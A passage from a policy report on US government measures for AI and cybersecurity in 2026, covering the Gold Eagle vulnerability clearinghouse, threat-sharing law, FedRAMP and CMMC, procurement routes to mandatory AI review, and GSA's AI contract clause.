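| Notification | The coordinators contact the software's maker | Volunteer maintainers are already struggling to keep up |
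| Patching | The maker writes the patch, and users install it | The clearinghouse cannot order anyone to fix a flaw |

Timing matters in the last two steps because if one party publishes a flaw early, attackers learn about it before users can protect themselves. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, which predates Gold Eagle, aims to have the agency, the maker and the person who found the flaw publish at the same time.

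The government can probably contribute most by helping to rank vulnerabilities by urgency. A company can judge how much damage a flaw could do on its own network, but intelligence agencies may know that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a particular kind of water pump or hospital system. Sharing that knowledge is risky because an unusually urgent warning about an obscure product can reveal what the agencies know.

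The NSA's involvement could also make companies cautious about reporting flaws. The agency spies on foreign systems, so a company might worry that the NSA would exploit a reported flaw before the software's maker fixed it. The executive order does not prohibit this.

### What Gold Eagle had done by late 2026

On launch day, a senior official said that Gold Eagle was already receiving and validating reports, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Its administrators were still building a system to tell companies about the flaws without leaks. The government doesn't appear to have since published how many flaws Gold Eagle has validated or helped to patch. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, had recommended setting a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

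CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that a new CISA platform would open on September 17 and become compulsory for reports to the agency after November 17. People could still use the older VINCE portal to contact CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon. A researcher with an urgent finding therefore has to choose among two government-funded portals and the software's maker.

Several experts doubted from the beginning that Gold Eagle would achieve much, as Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported. Alex Stamos, the security chief of an AI coding company, said that private companies were already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have each set up a project to coordinate the repair of flaws. Stamos also argued that the administration should restaff CISA, which Congress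 tasked with warning companies about flaws, instead of creating something new. Treasury has close ties to large banks, some of which were early users of Mythos, but Moussouris noted that it lacks the decades of trust that researchers and software makers have built with CISA and the center at Carnegie Mellon.

Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target". *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) describes a December 1 hearing at which banking regulators defended their security after hackers breached a Treasury system. The center at Carnegie Mellon built Gold Eagle's intake system, so the breach does not show that hackers can reach Gold Eagle's reports, but it gives companies a reason to ask who can read them. At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the reports.

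On October 4, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in it. This is odd because CISA handles many of the vulnerability reports that those companies are supposed to send.

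### Memorandum 11 and threats to the developers

Trump's most direct instruction on protecting AI developers from theft is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The partnerships may include:

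- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint red-team exercises on AI systems;
- help with vetting employees;
- security research that companies cannot do alone;
- better physical and cyber protection for data centers;
- technical support like that which defense contractors receive.

Vetting could be especially useful, because a private employer cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's links to foreign spy agencies. Section 4(c) also mentions malicious distillation, or copying a model by training another on its answers. But the word "may" lets the agencies offer very little, and they do not have to report publicly on what they offer.

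Under Section 4(e), the Director of National Intelligence must prioritize collecting and analyzing information about foreign AI that threatens US security or competitiveness. This intelligence could reveal what a foreign developer has copied, but it is less directly useful to an American company that wants to know who is trying to break into its network.

The FBI is the lead agency for catching foreign spies inside the United States. Its director is one of the memorandum's addressees, but the memorandum gives the FBI no specific task. The call for "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, which GovExec reported as directed at agencies such as the FBI, is part of a general policy on giving national security staff access to advanced models. It applies to the FBI only as part of the wider national security community. The FBI can still warn a developer about a spy under its ordinary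 powers.

The memorandum replaced one that President Biden signed in October 2024, which went further on this point. According to GovCIO's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*, Biden made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority. He also directed agencies to give developers the "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" they needed to protect their work. Trump's memorandum makes sharing such information optional, so agencies can continue it, though the classified annex may contain stronger instructions.

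Another section tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though it allows temporary exceptions for purposes such as sharing threat intelligence.

### What developers tell each other

Developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is the most notable absence. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

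- weaknesses in AI models, such as ways to get around their safeguards;
- threats to the models, such as who may be trying to steal or manipulate them;
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill in hacking or in developing biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared information including security flaws, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures. It said the exchange had helped members improve their security, but this is the Forum's account of its own work.

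The members have also worked together against distillation. According to a summary by Claw Times, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Cooperation is easier here than on most security problems, because a copier blocked by one developer can move to the next. Warning others about suspicious accounts also reveals less about a developer's weaknesses than admitting that someone broke into its network.

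The Forum's agreement covers exchanges among its members. Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that a developer can also voluntarily brief an agency on a new capability or threat, on whatever terms the two agree. Two days after Trump ordered a new channel, Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing ones like these. He has an interest in the outcome because he runs one, but his argument that trust takes time to build also applies to Treasury.

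### Why companies withhold information, and what the law protects

Reporting a threat can harm the company that reports it. A customer could sue over data the company shared, or a regulator could use the report as evidence of negligence. Competitors that discuss which customers to cut off could face an antitrust case. Journalists and rivals can request federal records, and an agency may leak or lose what it receives.

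The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces most of these risks. The Act is separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials. It allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators", which describe or identify a threat and can include software flaws, and "defensive measures", which detect or stop one. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describe the main protections.

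| Reason to withhold | Protection under the 2015 act | What remains uncertain or unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | No liability for sharing that follows the act's rules | Reports to the government generally have to go through a Homeland Security channel |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures | Price-fixing and boycotts remain illegal |
| Public-records requests | Shared indicators and measures are exempt from disclosure | Other information depends on the ordinary exemptions |
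| Regulators | Agencies may not use shared information to punish lawful conduct | They may use it when writing some new rules |
| Loss of trade secrets or legal privilege | Sharing does not waive either | A leak can still destroy a secret's value |
| Leaks and hacking | Agencies must limit access and protect the information | No legal rule can guarantee that they succeed |

The act suits Gold Eagle better than the Forum because its definitions cover flaws in ordinary software. A model's skill at designing a pathogen is probably not a cyber threat indicator, and neither is a suspicion that a job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. It is less clear whether the act covers distillation. The act excludes conduct that solely violates consumer terms of service, and a company that copies a model through ordinary accounts might argue that this is all it did. Meserole told Congress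 that companies need clearer guidance on antitrust, export controls and public disclosure, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

Wiley's lawyers also weren't sure that the act covers everything companies might do through Gold Eagle. They suggested that the terms of participation could add missing protections. A contract could require the government to keep a report confidential, for example, but it could not create an exemption from antitrust law or stop a third party from suing.

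### Whether the 2015 act is still in force

The act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. It first lapsed on September 30, 2025, for about six weeks during a government shutdown, and Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported that a House spending bill introduced on December 8 would extend it to March 19.

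The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law. Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has insisted that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

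An official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. The official was trying to persuade Congress to act, however, and Computer Weekly reported that the first lapse seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing. That lapse was short, and companies could expect Congress to renew the act, so a permanent lapse would probably matter more, especially to a company deciding whether to join a new program.

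### Whether members contribute or only receive

Legal protection makes sharing safer but gives companies little reason to share. A company in a sharing program benefits from other members' warnings even if it sends none, and each warning it sends takes staff time and may reveal a weakness.

Nextgov reported in June 2018 that only six organizations outside the federal government were sending indicators to Automated Indicator Sharing, the Department of Homeland Security's main program under the 2015 act, while about 190 were receiving them. In 2024, the department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns. A program that depends on so few contributors can shrink quickly, even if it still has many members.

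These figures cover one government program. There is less public evidence on how many members contribute to the information sharing and analysis centers that industries run themselves, some of which date from the late 1990s. An industry source cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Vital cyber data-sharing law appears likely to expire amid looming government shutdown* said it is hard to measure how effective threat sharing is compared with having none. A member may also have a fair reason to receive information without contributing any. A rural hospital, for example, may have nothing new to report, and protecting it is one of the main purposes of sharing.

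The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have no such excuse, since each runs large systems that attackers target. In a group that small, the others would probably notice if one member shared nothing. The Forum could also let outsiders judge by publishing how many members contributed in a given year and how many warnings led someone to change their defenses, without revealing the warnings. Gold Eagle could publish similar figures, along with the number of flaws that software makers patched because of its reports.

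## How earlier security schemes became conditions of federal sales: FedRAMP and CMMC

Sharing programs such as Gold Eagle depend on companies that choose to take part, but as a customer, the government can require companies to meet security standards. It has done so through two schemes, FedRAMP for cloud services and CMMC for defense contractors. Both started as government policy and later became conditions of certain federal sales. Proposals for AI contracts often borrow from one or the other. FedRAMP has been a working requirement for more than a decade, but the Pentagon suspended the most demanding part of CMMC in July 2026, four months before it was due to start.

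### FedRAMP's path from guidance to statute

Before FedRAMP, each agency checked the security of a cloud service for itself, so a supplier with ten federal customers could go through ten reviews. In December 2011 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, told agencies to use FedRAMP as a common process. The memo placed no duty on companies, but Jessica Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) describes how FedRAMP quickly became the practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress put the program into law only in December 2022, when it passed the FedRAMP Authorization Act. Under the act, agencies must presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate for their own use. As passed, the act expires in December 2027.

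A company that wants a FedRAMP authorization first classifies its service as Low, Moderate or High by how much harm a breach could do. The standard list of security controls has 156 entries for Low and 410 for High. The company writes a plan explaining how it meets each control and pays an accredited outside firm to test them. An agency then reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and other agencies can reuse the file. Afterward the company has to keep scanning for flaws and pay for a new assessment every year.

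Authorization under the traditional process commonly took a year or more. The company also needed an agency to sponsor it, so a startup with no agency customers could be unable to get the authorization it needed to sell to them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in January 2024 that agencies' and companies' estimates of the cost ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because agencies did not track costs in the same way.

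The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, began a reform called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. It replaces much of the written description of controls with evidence that software can collect and check, and its pilot let companies apply without a sponsor. That July, the agency announced that it had authorized 114 services so far in the fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total. Its final review took about five weeks, down from over a year, though companies still needed time to prepare. In August 2025, the agency gave priority to AI chat services for federal employees.

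A FedRAMP authorization covers only the systems that deliver a particular service to the government, not a developer's training cluster. A developer may not need its own authorization. Anthropic's Claude reached the High level in 2025 through Google's and Amazon's clouds, so much of the security that federal assessors examined belonged to those two companies.

### How defense contractors came to vouch for themselves

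CMMC grew out of rules for protecting unclassified information. In November 2010, President Obama created the category of controlled unclassified information to replace a jumble of agency labels for sensitive but unclassified material, such as technical drawings of a weapon part. Since 2016, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the government has required contractors that hold nonpublic contract information to meet 15 basic security requirements. For controlled unclassified information, a clause in the DFARS, the Pentagon's additions to the federal purchasing rules, requires contractors to meet the 110 requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171.

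For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they complied. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they lacked many of the required controls, including some of the most basic (Schoemaker 2024, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*). The audit covered only a few of the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 suppliers, but it discredited this trust-based system. From November 2020, contractors had to score themselves against the 110 requirements and report the result.

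The Pentagon created CMMC the same year to check those claims. The first version would have required most suppliers to pass an independent assessment before they could win a contract. Suppliers and some agencies objected to the bureaucracy and the use of private auditors. In response, the Pentagon revised the plan, cutting the number of suppliers that needed an audit from 221,286 to 78,085, according to Schoemaker. Officials finished the program's rules in October 2024, and the contract clause took effect on November 10, 2025, nine years after the requirements it was meant to help enforce.

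The contracting officer enters the required CMMC level in the contract clause. Subcontractors must also report their own self-assessments and affirm that they still comply, under the final rule in the Federal Register (2025). The rule exempts purchases that consist solely of commercial off-the-shelf items. A developer that sells the Pentagon the same software it sells everyone else might therefore be exempt, although a model that runs on the developer's servers may count as a service, which the exemption does not cover.

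| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who checks | Status since July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic contract information | 15 | The company, every year | In force |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defense-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years | Self-assessment in force; outside assessment suspended |
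| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessment center, every three years | Suspended |

Companies at Levels 2 and 3 must also affirm every year that they still comply. False affirmations can lead to a False Claims Act case.

### Scoring a contractor at Level 2

A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much the gap matters (McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*). Deductions can exceed 110, so the lowest possible score is −203. A company with gaps can still get a conditional status if it scores at least 88, or 80 percent of the total. Under the federal regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, the open gaps must also generally be worth only one point each.

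Take an imaginary company that makes housings for military drones and stores the Pentagon's drawings of them:

| Gap | Points lost | Can it stay open for now? |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps no system logs that would help trace an intruder | 5 | No |
| Only administrators and remote users need multifactor authentication | 3 | No |
| Ten smaller gaps, such as screens that do not lock when idle | 10 | Yes |

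The company scores 110 − 18 = 92, or 84 percent, which is above the threshold, but it still fails because of the two larger gaps. If it starts keeping logs and extends multifactor authentication to everyone, its score rises to 100 and it can get conditional status. That is enough to win a contract, but the status lapses if the company doesn't close the other ten gaps within the 180 days allowed by the Federal Register rule. A few one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors, must be in place from the start.

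Before outside checks were required, a company could overstate its own security score. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported a score of 104. A consultant it had hired told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It also used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met the equivalent of FedRAMP's Moderate level. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case, and the whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000.

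The settlement shows that the government can use the act to punish a contractor for a false score, at least with a whistleblower and a consultant's report to prove it. This is a slow way to improve security, because the wrong score went uncorrected for more than two years. But the numerical score made the case simpler, because investigators could compare two numbers.

### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

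During CMMC's first year, contracts were to require mainly self-assessments. Phase 2, due on November 10, 2026, would have made an outside assessment a condition of many contracts. On July 13, the Department of War suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones in its announcement *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The accompanying memo, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026), called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly. It cited prohibitive costs and, according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, a severe shortage of assessors.

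Assessors were in short supply. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* cites the Pentagon's estimate that about 76,000 businesses would need outside assessments. According to GAO, there were 92 authorized assessment firms in December 2025, with 633 certified assessors between them. If each assessment takes two assessors and a company needs one every three years, each assessor would have to work on about 80 a year. GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessment capacity. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation to make one, then suspended the requirement four months later.

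The argument about costs is weaker. The Pentagon estimates that an outside assessment would cost a company between $104,670 and $117,768. The head of the Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at "as much as $600,000", according to GovConWire, and the assessment would be about a fifth of that upper figure. Much of the rest is presumably the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, which still apply. The suspension saves that money only for companies that have not been meeting the requirements already in their contracts.

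Contractors' comments suggest the same. Federal News Network obtained internal summaries of 997 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, respondents often complained about software licenses, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect, and some also complained about the price of assessments. Hive Systems sells services to companies seeking certification, so it has an interest in the program's survival, but here it is relaying Federal News Network's reporting.

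Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a better argument, that an assessment records a company's security on one occasion while attackers keep changing their methods. But replacing an infrequent outside check with a company's own word does not make the checking more continuous. Davies also complained that CMMC protects data but neglects the machines on a factory floor. She told a conference in September that more than half of the respondents supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Many of them were contractors that would otherwise have had to pay for an assessment. Katie Arrington, who earlier held Davies' post and helped create CMMC, opposed any loosening of the standard (Arrington, 2026, *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*).

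The Pentagon told its contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts too, at the latest before exercising the next option to extend them. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) still lets contracting officers require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and the Pentagon plans to have its own staff carry out some assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, including a possible narrower restart of Phase 2, but that the Pentagon had not adopted them.

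In December a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, arguing that it had bypassed public rulemaking. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reported that the firm filed a day before Davies' confirmation hearing to become national cyber director. The firm loses business if assessments stop, but its argument matters to anyone who invests in meeting a federal standard. If an official can suspend a published rule by memo, a company that prepared early has wasted some of its money and will probably wait next time.

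The reasons for the suspension apply poorly to frontier AI developers. There are perhaps a dozen of them, not 76,000, and a $118,000 assessment would be a trivial expense for a company that spends billions on computing. Finding assessors who can test whether an intruder could copy a model's weights would be harder, because current assessors trained to check the 110 requirements. Schoemaker recommends scaling audits to the risk a system poses, which would favor auditing a frontier developer thoroughly and letting a small reseller assess itself.

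### Tillipman's three routes from voluntary to required

Executive Order 14409 calls its review of frontier models voluntary and rules out a mandatory license. Tillipman argues that federal purchasing could still make the review compulsory for sellers through a statute, the executive branch's purchasing rules, or the terms of individual contracts.

A statute is the most visible of these routes. Tillipman's example is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other large customers began asking for the same documents. Many companies found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. Security for model weights could spread in a similar way, because a developer that improves the security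 of a shared training cluster protects all its customers' models. But a developer could instead set up a separate, well-protected system for the government, which is easier than designing a separate version of a product.

Presidents can change the terms of federal contracts without Congress. An executive order leads to an OMB memo, and then to changes in the purchasing rules or, more quickly, temporary exceptions from them. This happened in 2025 with an order against "woke AI". The Energy Department has since told its contracting officers to put a related clause into applicable contracts and declared compliance "material" to eligibility for award and payment. That wording should help the government in any later case under the False Claims Act, which covers only material falsehoods.

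The least visible route requires no general rule. A contracting officer can reward participation in the frontier-model review when comparing bids, or consider it when judging whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract. A large contractor can also require the developer of any model it builds into its product to participate. Most agencies cannot test a frontier model themselves, so Tillipman expects them to rely on a credential from an agency that can. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the General Services Administration's platform for testing and adopting AI.

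An agency can use such a credential as a floor or as a scoring advantage. A bidder that does not meet a floor cannot win, while a scoring advantage improves a bidder's rating without excluding anyone. Suppose an agency gives 10 points out of 100 for taking part in the review. Developer A skips it and earns 82 of the other 90 points, while developer B takes part and earns 75. B wins 85 to 82. If A's model had been good enough to earn 86, A would have won without the review. With a floor, A would have lost in both cases.

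Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because it changes companies' behavior before anyone announces a mandate. That is plausible when bids are close, but a developer whose model is clearly the best can ignore the advantage, and its weights may be the ones thieves want most. A minimum security requirement would apply to that developer too, but if the developer didn't meet it, the agency would have to give up the best model or grant an exception. An official who expects to grant exceptions may prefer a scoring advantage because it isn't presented as absolute.

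Tillipman cites FedRAMP and CMMC as evidence that voluntary frameworks become requirements and "outlast the administrations that create them". FedRAMP fits this description well, but CMMC fits it less well because the Pentagon suspended outside assessments 20 days after the article appeared. Companies must still meet the underlying security requirements and assess themselves. The outside assessments were easier to remove, perhaps because they were the newest part and companies were billed separately for them. An AI framework could become binding in the same uneven way, so that developers must promise good security but nobody checks whether they provide it.

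It would also be hard to challenge. A company that loses a contract can normally protest the terms of the competition or how the agency applied them. Tillipman doubts that a company could use such a protest to contest the classified benchmark behind a covered frontier model. FedRAMP, by contrast, became a condition of federal sales with a public list of controls that any supplier could read before deciding whether to bid.

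### A proposal to withhold contracts after a failed review

Some advocates want to skip the gradual stages. On May 11, 2026, three weeks before Trump signed the order, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the administration to screen frontier models before release and deny government contracts to companies whose models fail. Godoy (2026) reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that the rule would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them.

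This minimum standard would apply to the whole company, so it would have more force than a term in a single contract. A developer could not release a dangerous model to the public while selling a safer one to the Pentagon. The thresholds would exempt startups. Because the large developers all want federal business, most would have a reason to cooperate.

Opponents of mandatory reviews mainly object that the reviews would slow American developers in their race with China. According to Tillipman, this was the loudest public complaint about drafts of Trump's order, and industry leaders also feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement. Any delay would depend heavily on who did the testing. Judging by its budget, CAISI has a few dozen employees at most, and a required review by an understaffed office could hold up a release for reasons unrelated to safety.

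It is also unclear what would count as failing the review. The group wants reviewers to look for skill at cyberattacks and at developing weapons. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, but agencies need such a model to repair their own systems. If high capability alone counted as failure, the government would refuse to buy its best defensive tools while the developer kept selling them to others. The rule would make more sense if it tested whether the developer's safeguards were strong enough for the model's capabilities. Those safeguards should include protection against theft, but the letter, as Godoy reports it, is mainly about what the models can do.

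Finally, losing federal contracts may not deter a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. The government awarded only $3.3 billion in AI contracts in 2022, according to Schoemaker. The market has grown since then, but a developer with a very profitable model could still decide to release it and forgo federal sales.

### RAND's comparison of seven compliance regimes

Mitch and colleagues at RAND looked beyond purchasing. They studied seven American schemes that enforce security standards, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They identified four elements that a scheme needs:

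- an organization with the authority, money and expertise to run it;
- clear security requirements;
- a way to verify compliance, such as audits and mandatory reports;
- penalties, or benefits that the organization can withdraw.

When any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps remained. CMMC, for example, had detailed requirements and the threat of a lost contract, but too few assessors to verify compliance on the planned schedule. RAND also advises matching the requirements to each company's risk and abilities, and consulting those affected.

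The researchers then sketched three possible schemes for AI developers and compared them with voluntary cooperation. The ratings are their own judgments:

| Approach | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for high-risk developers | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | High | High | High |
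| Authorization to sell to the government | An AI branch of FedRAMP, under OMB policy and purchasing rules | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by the industry | A consortium of companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Low | Low | Very low |

RAND thinks mandatory standards may be justified if officials believe frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that an industry scheme or voluntary partnership may be enough if they see less danger. Only the mandatory scheme explicitly aims to protect developers against foreign states. It would include government penetration tests, in-person inspections and whistleblower protections, and its regulator could suspend a developer's operations.

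The purchasing scheme would work much like FedRAMP. A developer would determine its level, write a security plan, pay an outside assessor and obtain an authorization that the government could suspend or revoke. This would be the quickest of the three formal schemes to set up, because officials could build on an existing program without waiting for Congress.

The scheme RAND sketches would also inherit a weakness, because it scales the requirements to the sensitivity of the government's data and the effects of the government's use. An agency that uses a frontier model to summarize public comments handles little sensitive data, so its supplier might need only the lowest level of security. But the Pentagon could be using the same model weights for secret work, and a foreign intelligence service would gain as much by stealing them from either system. To prevent such a theft, a purchasing scheme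 would have to set the security level by the model's capabilities and apply it wherever the developer keeps a copy of the weights.

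## Civilian purchases: the General Services Administration's AI contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates common terms that civilian agencies use for most of their AI purchases. A standard AI clause for these purchases took effect in October 2026. It protects what officials type into a model and what they get back, but does little to prevent theft of the model itself.

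### Models for a dollar

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts from which any agency can order. Under a program called OneGov, it also negotiates discounts directly with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. In August and September 2025, GSA announced introductory offers that were almost free:

| Company | Product | Price | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year |
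| Anthropic | Claude | $1 per agency | One year |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026 |
| xAI | Grok | $0.42 per agency | 18 months |

GSA later contracted with smaller companies as well. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported in October on a deal with a Maryland firm that offers agencies discounts until September 30, 2028.

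The firm is separate from USAi, the platform that GSA opened in August 2025 so that agencies could try models from several developers for free. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, which could help the many agencies that have no testers of their own. But testing a model's answers does not show how well its developer protects the weights.

A nominal price weakens the buyer's bargaining position, because no developer will change its security practices to collect a dollar. It also makes the False Claims Act a much weaker deterrent, since triple damages on a $1 loss come to $3, although a court could still add a fine for each false claim. If GSA had asked developers to keep their model weights on isolated networks at these prices, they would have had little financial reason to agree.

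However, the developers presumably made these offers to win users and later sales. Suppose a department has 50,000 users and the normal price is $30 per user per month. Its first paid year would cost $18 million, and it could ask for security terms in return before signing the contract. By then, though, its staff may depend on the product, and the developer will know that. A department that has kept a second model in use, which USAi makes easier, can bargain harder.

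### The draft of March 2026

GSA published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026, soon after the government's public break with Anthropic, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted. It used the comment process for routine Schedule updates instead of formal rulemaking, which left companies very little time to respond, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA relied on two Office of Management and Budget memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22, as authority for the clause's terms.

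The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every kind of AI. Its main terms were:

- Within 30 days of winning a contract, the seller must disclose all the AI systems it uses for the work, and whether anyone has modified them to comply with a foreign government's or a commercial framework.
- The seller may use only American AI systems, without any components that foreign entities made, developed or control.
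- The seller and its suppliers must keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, restrict and log human review of it, and delete it when the contract ends.
- They may not use government data to train or improve any model, or to guide their marketing or business decisions.
- They must report a confirmed or suspected security incident to CISA and the contracting officer within 72 hours, then send daily updates until they resolve it.
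- The government may use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system may not refuse a request because of the seller's or developer's discretionary policies.
- The seller is responsible for its AI suppliers' compliance, even if those suppliers have no contract with the government.

"Government data" covers what officials submit and what the system produces. The ban on refusals did not require developers to retrain a model or alter its weights, but it could apply to filters they add to it. Some of those filters block requests for help with hacking, so an intruder who took over an official's account might face fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer.

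Several other terms would have increased state capacity. The government could run its own automated tests on the deployed system at any time and keep the methods secret. The seller had seven days to report any change that materially weakened the system's safeguards, and had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. These would have been contractual rights, whereas CAISI's testing agreements depend on the developers' goodwill. The terms covered only systems the government was buying, so officials would still have needed a developer's voluntary cooperation to test a model it kept to itself.

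### The redraft and the clause in force

GSA published a redraft on June 17 and took comments until August 3. In its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA explained that it needed more feedback before acting because the subject was complex. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the two drafts in detail. The redraft applied only to large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to user requests.

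At the end of September, GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, an approved departure from its purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts. Contracting officers could use it immediately and may add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave October 19 as the effective date. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in a November 6 update, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026).

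The clause is therefore in force, but it is not yet a formal regulation. GSA still plans a rulemaking with another round of public comment. Until then, it can rescind the clause as easily as the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

| Subject | March draft | June redraft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI systems | LLMs that process government data, unless they are incidental or part of a common product | Products the government buys in which an LLM is a material feature |
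| Origin | American systems only | Preference for US-based developers free of foreign compulsion; incidental foreign parts allowed | Sellers need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Suppliers | Seller responsible for all AI suppliers | Separate flow-down terms for four kinds of supplier | Flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
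| Reporting violations of the clause | No separate duty | Any known violation, within 72 hours | Material violations, within 72 hours |
| Seller's share of the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

The redraft restricted human access to data more strictly than the March draft, requiring automated controls to keep the companies' staff from reading government data during normal operations. It also narrowed the government's license from any lawful purpose to the purposes stated in the contract, but kept the ban on refusals based on discretionary policies.

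### Objections from industry and civil liberties groups

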